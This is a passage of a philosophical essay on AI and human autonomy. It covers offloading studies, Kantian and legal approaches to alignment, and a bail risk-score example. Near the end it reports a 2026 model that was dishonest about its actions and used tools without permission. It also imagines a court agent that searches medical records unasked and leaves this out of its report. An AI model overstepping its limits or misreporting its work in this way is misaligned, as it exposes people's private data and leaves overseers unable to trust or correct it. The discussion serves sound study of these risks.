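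A larger trial with fractions showed a smaller gap, with people who had used AI scoring 71% and those who had not scoring 77%, and no clear difference in skipping. AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers scored 65%, while those who said they had asked for hints or clarifications scored 76%, about the same as the people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between them. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so Liu and colleagues cannot tell whether the effect lasts until the next day, let alone whether years of drafting with a chatbot would leave the librarian unable to argue a case.

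Jan Slaby objects to the picture of a user who deliberately picks up a resource. He describes "mind invasion", in which social and technical infrastructures shape people's feelings and actions from outside, often against their earlier leanings and to the benefit of companies or institutions. Noller concludes that extended cognition is never neutral and that a theory of it must address power and conflict. He can accept Slaby's point easily because he had already given up the idea of a user who stands apart from her tool. But it leaves him with less to say about where influence becomes invasion.

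Haraldsen argues that digital technologies bring "economic agency" into people's thinking. Writing and the old arts of memory generally served the aims of the people who used them, whereas many digital systems serve the interests of the company behind them. Noller adopts this as one of the main differences between AI and earlier aids to thought. It fits his theory better than he makes explicit, because a heteronomous intelligence can receive purposes from several people at once, and the librarian is only one of them. If the company earns more when she comes back more often, it has a reason to make the draft pleasant to accept.

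Noller's replies are mostly concessions, and he still needs a way to tell a good extension from a bad one. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues offer one in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (2025). They call a person a moral agent if she can choose freely, can deliberate about what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and is motivated and able to act on the result. They imagine devices that affect each of these conditions. Riku cannot read other people's emotions, but a helmet that recognises them lets him take into account that he has upset someone. Reko's assistant plans his days and supplies his replies until his choices come from the device. Jari deliberates from false memories that a memory enhancer has given him. Sari hands her hard moral decisions to a device and loses the motivation to do right herself.

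The librarian is in Jari's position if she relies on the invented survey, and in Reko's if she regularly sends off whatever the draft recommends. Telakivi and colleagues suggest counting the device as part of the agent when it helps make her a moral agent, and as suppressing her when it does the opposite. Their cases are thought experiments and do not show how often either happens. But Telakivi and colleagues offer a criterion that Noller lacks, and it does not depend on how closely a person and a system are integrated.

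### Are the purposes still her own?

Noller ends *Extended human agency* by asking that AI become transparent to "our original and autonomously given purposes". A year later, he writes that technology shapes human purposes. If he is right on both points, AI should serve purposes that it has helped to form.

Kant's account of desires and maxims suggests that a purpose is "original" to someone when she makes it her rule for reasons she is prepared to defend. The word cannot mean that she thought of the purpose without outside help, because almost no purpose would qualify. The librarian, for example, may have got the idea of Sunday opening from her predecessor. On this reading, an idea from a chatbot can become her own in the same way as a desire or a friend's advice. Noller seems to rely on something similar, since he acknowledges using ChatGPT for language and ideas in the 2025 paper but calls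 the paper's arguments his own.

Clicking "accept" is not enough for this. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers had 1,501 British adults express opinions on political questions and gave them AI paragraphs generated from their own ratings, notes or text. The writers were asked to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they made changes only 23% of the time, and mostly small ones. Some paragraphs may already have reflected the writers' opinions. But the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control while they took up the assistant's ideas, so a feeling of agreement is weak evidence that the ideas are the writer's own.

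The librarian's answer to a regular Sunday visitor who asks why she wants to close would be more telling. Whether the purpose is hers depends on whether she can explain, without going back to the chatbot, why longer weekday hours matter more and what would have changed her mind, not on where she found it.

Her reasons may also have come from the draft, in which case she is judging the proposal by the draft's own standards. The same can happen to the reader of a persuasive book. She can still question those standards as long as she has other things to judge by, such as her own Sundays at the desk or a colleague who disagrees. Noller can therefore keep "autonomously given" if he drops "original". But then a purpose's history no longer settles whether it is autonomous, and a person can be wrong about which of her purposes are.

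### Does reflection need friction?

Making an idea one's own takes time, and Noller's ideal of integration seems to leave little time for it. His 2022 essay describes everyday practices that "seamlessly involve" AI, whose use flows "without any friction" into a context of human reasons. In 2025, discussing Aagaard's criticism, he lists friction, dependency and the erosion of capacities as things AI may cause. But the librarian's problem was too little friction. If the chatbot had asked her what Sunday opening was for before it produced a draft, she might have thought about it.

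His wish for AI to be "transparent" is similarly ambiguous. Something can be transparent because its user stops noticing it, like a pair of glasses, or because anyone can inspect it, like a council's accounts. Telakivi and colleagues point out that AI devices can be transparent in use even when people do not know how they work. Noller needs AI to be open to inspection, but seamless use tends to provide the first kind of transparency.

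In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) attached a small penalty to AI help in an experiment with 124 people. Participants solved logic puzzles, and in the middle phase some could give up a fraction of a point to reveal an object's position. Those with the smaller penalty asked for help about twice as often (6.67 times on average against 3.33) and improved less by the end than people who had no AI. Both differences are statistically weak. Learning was more clearly linked to independent effort. People who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help gained more skill, and the number of requests made no difference once the researchers accounted for this effort.

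Noller's ideal can survive if it applies to how people operate a system and not to the judgement the system assists. A slow website doesn't give anyone more autonomy, and a chatbot could work smoothly while still asking the librarian for her own recommendation first, or presenting the best case for staying open alongside the case for closing. Liu and colleagues doubt that such measures would be enough. They call changes like a Socratic chatbot "band-aids" because people would still be tempted to hand over the work, and they want developers to optimise for what people can later do without AI.

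## AI in legal decisions: alignment as a matter of human institutions

A librarian who relies too much on a chatbot mainly puts her own judgement at risk, but a judge who does so may send someone to jail. In *Agency and alignment* (2026), Saša Josifović, a philosopher at the University of Cologne, and Noller take law as their model for how AI should fit into human life. They apply Noller's account of AI to the alignment problem, which technologists and journalists discussed before most academic philosophers did.

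### Human values as data

Alignment means getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values. In *Kantian deontology for AI*, Sanwoolu (2025) uses Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a system told to make as many paperclips as possible to illustrate why alignment is needed. The system turns the Earth and much of the universe into paperclips, which fulfils the instruction but is not what anybody wanted. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) distinguishes the normative problem of how AI systems should act from the technical problem of making sure that they act that way.

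People find it hard to write their values down, so one approach is to have an AI system infer them from what people do. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a system observes someone's behaviour and estimates a reward function, a scoring rule that the behaviour seems to maximise. The system can then use this rule to choose its own actions.

Josifović and Noller object to treating values as data that a machine can infer. Their objection seems to rest on their emphasis on reasons, since the same pattern of decisions can have good or bad reasons behind it. A system that studied ten years of bail decisions might find that the judges usually jailed defendants who had no fixed address. The judges may have worried that a summons would never arrive, or they may have been prejudiced against homeless people. More decisions of the same kind would improve the system's predictions without showing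 whether the judges were right.

A defender of value learning could argue that if the data included the judges' written reasons and critics' responses to them, the system might predict quite well which reasons people would accept. This is a good reply, but predicting that people would accept a reason is different from giving it to the defendant and answering his objections.

### Practical autonomy and the normative interface

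The paper's argument starts from extended human agency, Noller's view that AI extends human purposes and is not itself a moral subject. If this is right, alignment has to concern how people use AI and whether they can justify that use, and cannot consist in giving a machine a good character.

The second step sets practical autonomy as the standard. This is the human capacity to act for reasons and to take responsibility where others can ask for a justification. It is a more social idea than Kant's autonomy. The bakery customer who returned the ten euros could act autonomously without telling anyone why, but a judge must give her reasons to the parties and to a higher court.

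The third step is a design concept, the normative interface, which connects a machine's behaviour with human norms. Most of the interface would consist of arrangements between people. OwnYourAI's *Agency and Alignment*, a consultancy's summary of the paper, lists institutional roles, procedural safeguards and public contestation among its mechanisms. Josifović and Noller set three requirements for the interface. The system's contribution must fit the purpose of the practice in which people use it (teleological coherence). People must be able to make sense of the output in terms of norms they share (normative intelligibility). Human beings must answer for the result (accountability).

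Law is their model case because it already has institutions for justifying decisions. A court has to state its reasons, the parties can dispute them, and everyone knows whose ruling it is. Most workplaces that use AI have no comparable institutions and would need to build them, using law as a model.

Kant might have found the choice odd. In a passage that Sanwoolu quotes, he writes that ethics leads to casuistry, the question of how to apply a maxim in a particular case, and that casuistry has no place in the doctrine of right, his theory of law. But a judge deciding bail today has to make this kind of case-by-case judgement. The law that Josifović and Noller need as a model therefore leaves judges more latitude than Kant's did.

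### An illustration: a judge receives a risk score

In an invented case, a man is accused of burglary, and a judge must decide whether he waits for trial at home or in jail. Her country's law allows jail only if he is likely to flee or seriously hurt someone. A program compares his record with those of earlier defendants and gives him a risk score of 7 out of 10.

To check for coherence of purpose, the judge has to ask what the score of 7 measures. Suppose it predicts whether the police will arrest the man again for any offence, even travelling without a ticket. The score may be accurate and still not measure what is legally relevant. The court should therefore keep a record of what the program predicts, what data it uses and which decision the court bought it for. The man's lawyer needs access to this record to argue that the score is irrelevant. The record would also show if judges had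 started using the program to decide on jail when the court had bought it only to decide who should get a reminder before a hearing.

Suppose instead that the score does predict flight. The supplier explains that two missed hearings added three points and the man's postcode added one. This explains the score, but a reason for jailing him must also be one the law recognises. The missed hearings can be such a reason, because a man who ignored two summonses may ignore a third. His lawyer can reply that he was in hospital on both dates, but has no similar reply to the postcode, since it is not something he did. To satisfy the requirement of intelligibility, the judge would have to know which factors went into the score, set aside those the law does not admit, and write a ruling that someone who had never seen the score could follow and dispute. If the supplier cannot say what produced the 7,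 the judge can at most treat it as a prompt to look at the file again.

The judge is responsible for the ruling because she is the one who jailed the man. The supplier is responsible for how well the program predicts, and the court's administrators for choosing it. The case file should record which version of the program produced the score, whether the judge saw the score before forming a view, and why she did or did not follow it. A higher court can then review her reasoning and release him. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (2026) similarly recommends that AI systems that help people organise information keep provenance, revision and authority visible, and let users reject or delete what the systems offer.

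The judge's signature does not prove that she made the decision herself. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) warns that people may excuse harmful outcomes by saying that "the system decided", and may follow a recommendation uncritically because they treat the AI as an expert. Accountability can make this worse. If the judge releases the man and he commits another burglary, newspapers will ask why she ignored his score of 7, but if she jails him, nobody will ever find out whether he would have attended every hearing, so it is safest for her to follow the score. A court could counter this by having a second judge regularly review a sample of the cases in which a colleague jailed someone with a high score.

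In Noller's terms, a judge who simply signs off on an AI's recommendation is as immature as the man who relies on his catechism. But he mostly harms himself, while she deprives another person of freedom. The remedy should therefore not depend on her courage alone. The 2026 paper improves on Noller's appeals to the individual user by treating responsible use of AI as something that institutions have to make possible.

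### Does the interface replace value learning?

Josifović and Noller write that alignment is achieved "through participation in norm-governed action spaces" rather than through "internalized value learning". This is plausible for the risk score, since the program only produces a number, and the court can set rules for its use without teaching the program any values.

Treating alignment as a matter of human institutions is much less plausible for a language model that reads a 400-page file and drafts the ruling. The model has to select what matters. If it leaves out a letter from a hospital, the judge may never learn that the letter exists, and a rule about who signs the ruling will not help. Developers have to train the model to treat such evidence as relevant and to report it accurately. They do this largely with human judgements of good and bad answers, which is a form of value learning.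 An interface for this system therefore presupposes value learning, which the paper seems to reject.

The claim is easier to defend if it means that value learning is not enough. Even if a model had learned very well what judges regard as relevant, the man would still be entitled to a ruling from someone who can answer for it. Value learning also depends on institutions, because someone has to decide whose judgements the system learns from. On this reading both approaches are needed, and Josifović and Noller have described the institutional side, which engineers are more likely to neglect.

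Others assign more of the task of alignment to the AI system itself. *Normative alignment*, a 2026 talk at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that prohibitions are often brittle in open-ended environments and that AI agents need "normative competence", such as an understanding of what a duty of care involves. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, shares Noller's interest in law but proposes a "law-first approach" to aligning the AI's own behaviour.

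### Kant's test inside the machine

Sanwoolu also starts from Kant but proposes nearly the opposite. Sanwoolu agrees that AI is heteronomous and cannot be a moral agent in Kant's sense, since it cannot act out of respect for the moral law. But a child who tells the truth only because her parents forbid lying still does the right thing. Sanwoolu concludes that developers can constrain AI morally without holding it morally accountable.

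The constraint is Kant's formula of universal law, the test that the bakery customer applied to keeping the money. The system would form a maxim for a possible action, test whether everyone could act on it without contradiction, and reject the action if the maxim failed. It would learn this from examples of how a Kantian agent behaves, through inverse reinforcement learning. Sanwoolu relies on the transformer to judge which facts belong in the maxim. This is the design behind today's language models, and it weighs the parts of a text in relation to one another. Sanwoolu calls this process functionally equivalent to practical judgement, but not the same thing.

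Sanwoolu tried a version of the test on Google's Gemini, which had not been trained for it. In the test case, Harry bakes bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini first gave Harry the maxim of using such an oven even though it wastes energy, and rejected it because resources would run out if everyone did the same. Sanwoolu observes that this is an argument from consequences, while a Kantian would look for a contradiction in what Harry wills. When asked for other maxims, Gemini suggested that Harry could use the oven because he could not afford a better one, which might pass. It also suggested that he could use it just once while working towards a sustainable solution, which it rated more likely to pass.

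Sanwoolu thinks the answers show some sensitivity to context. They also show that the system's verdict about the same loaf of bread depends on how it describes what Harry is doing. In the bail case, "jail everyone who scores above 6" may fail the test while "jail those who will probably flee if nothing milder would stop them" passes, and a system could produce either maxim for the same man. Sanwoolu concedes that Kant's readers have the same difficulty. But a human judge who picks a convenient description has to defend it against the man's lawyer. Sanwoolu's system could state its maxim, which would give the lawyer something to attack, but a person would still have to decide whether the description was fair.

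The proposals can therefore work together. A universal law test might block indefensible recommendations before a judge sees them, and the interface would deal with those that pass. The proposals still conflict over moral reasoning, which Sanwoolu thinks a machine can usefully learn to imitate, while Josifović and Noller give such imitation no role in achieving alignment.

### Systems that exceed their instructions

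In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns raised in internal safety tests (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times used external tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

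Suppose a court asks an AI agent to summarise the accused man's criminal record. The agent also searches a medical database without permission, adds what it finds, and leaves the search out of its report. The agent seems to have a purpose of its own, which would contradict the view that AI only extends human purposes. The case is more recent than Josifović and Noller's paper, so both this test of their view and the reply offered here on their behalf come from outside the paper.

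Josifović and Noller could reply that a system can exceed its instructions without setting itself an end. For Kant, setting an end is an act of freedom. Other people can force me to do things that serve their ends, but they cannot make me adopt an end. A robot mower that crosses into the neighbour's flower bed has exceeded its limits without adopting any end. Similarly, the agent may have searched the database because its training rewarded thorough summaries. Sanwoolu draws a related distinction between a system's operational independence and Kantian autonomy.

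The reply succeeds as a defence of their theory, and it is useful in practice because it prevents the developer or the court from blaming the agent. But it does not address the safety concern, because the man's medical history is in the file whether or not the agent set itself an end in Kant's sense. As such systems get better at finishing tasks without help, they can do more before anyone notices.

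Dishonest reports from the agent create another problem for the normative interface. The judge can answer for her ruling only if she knows how it came about, and the court cannot hold anyone to account if the record is false. So the court should not rely on the agent's own report. The database could keep its own log and block any search that a clerk has not approved. Josifović and Noller favour institutional arrangements like these, which would work even if the agent had learned nothing about privacy.

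They would work less well where nobody foresaw the action. Courts mostly correct mistakes afterwards, and an appeal cannot undo a leak of medical records. The agent's own tendency to stop and ask matters a great deal in such cases. OpenAI calls model alignment its "primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour and combines it with monitoring. In its safety overview for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, the company reported that the model stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra's setback shows that such gains can be lost in the next model.

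The cancelled release gives some support to both approaches. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision. People set a standard, withheld the model when it fell short, and gave their reasons, much as Josifović and Noller would want. But the standard concerned the model's own behaviour, and the company is responding by working to make future models safer. An institution can require a system to stay within its instructions, but it also needs engineers who know how to build such a system.
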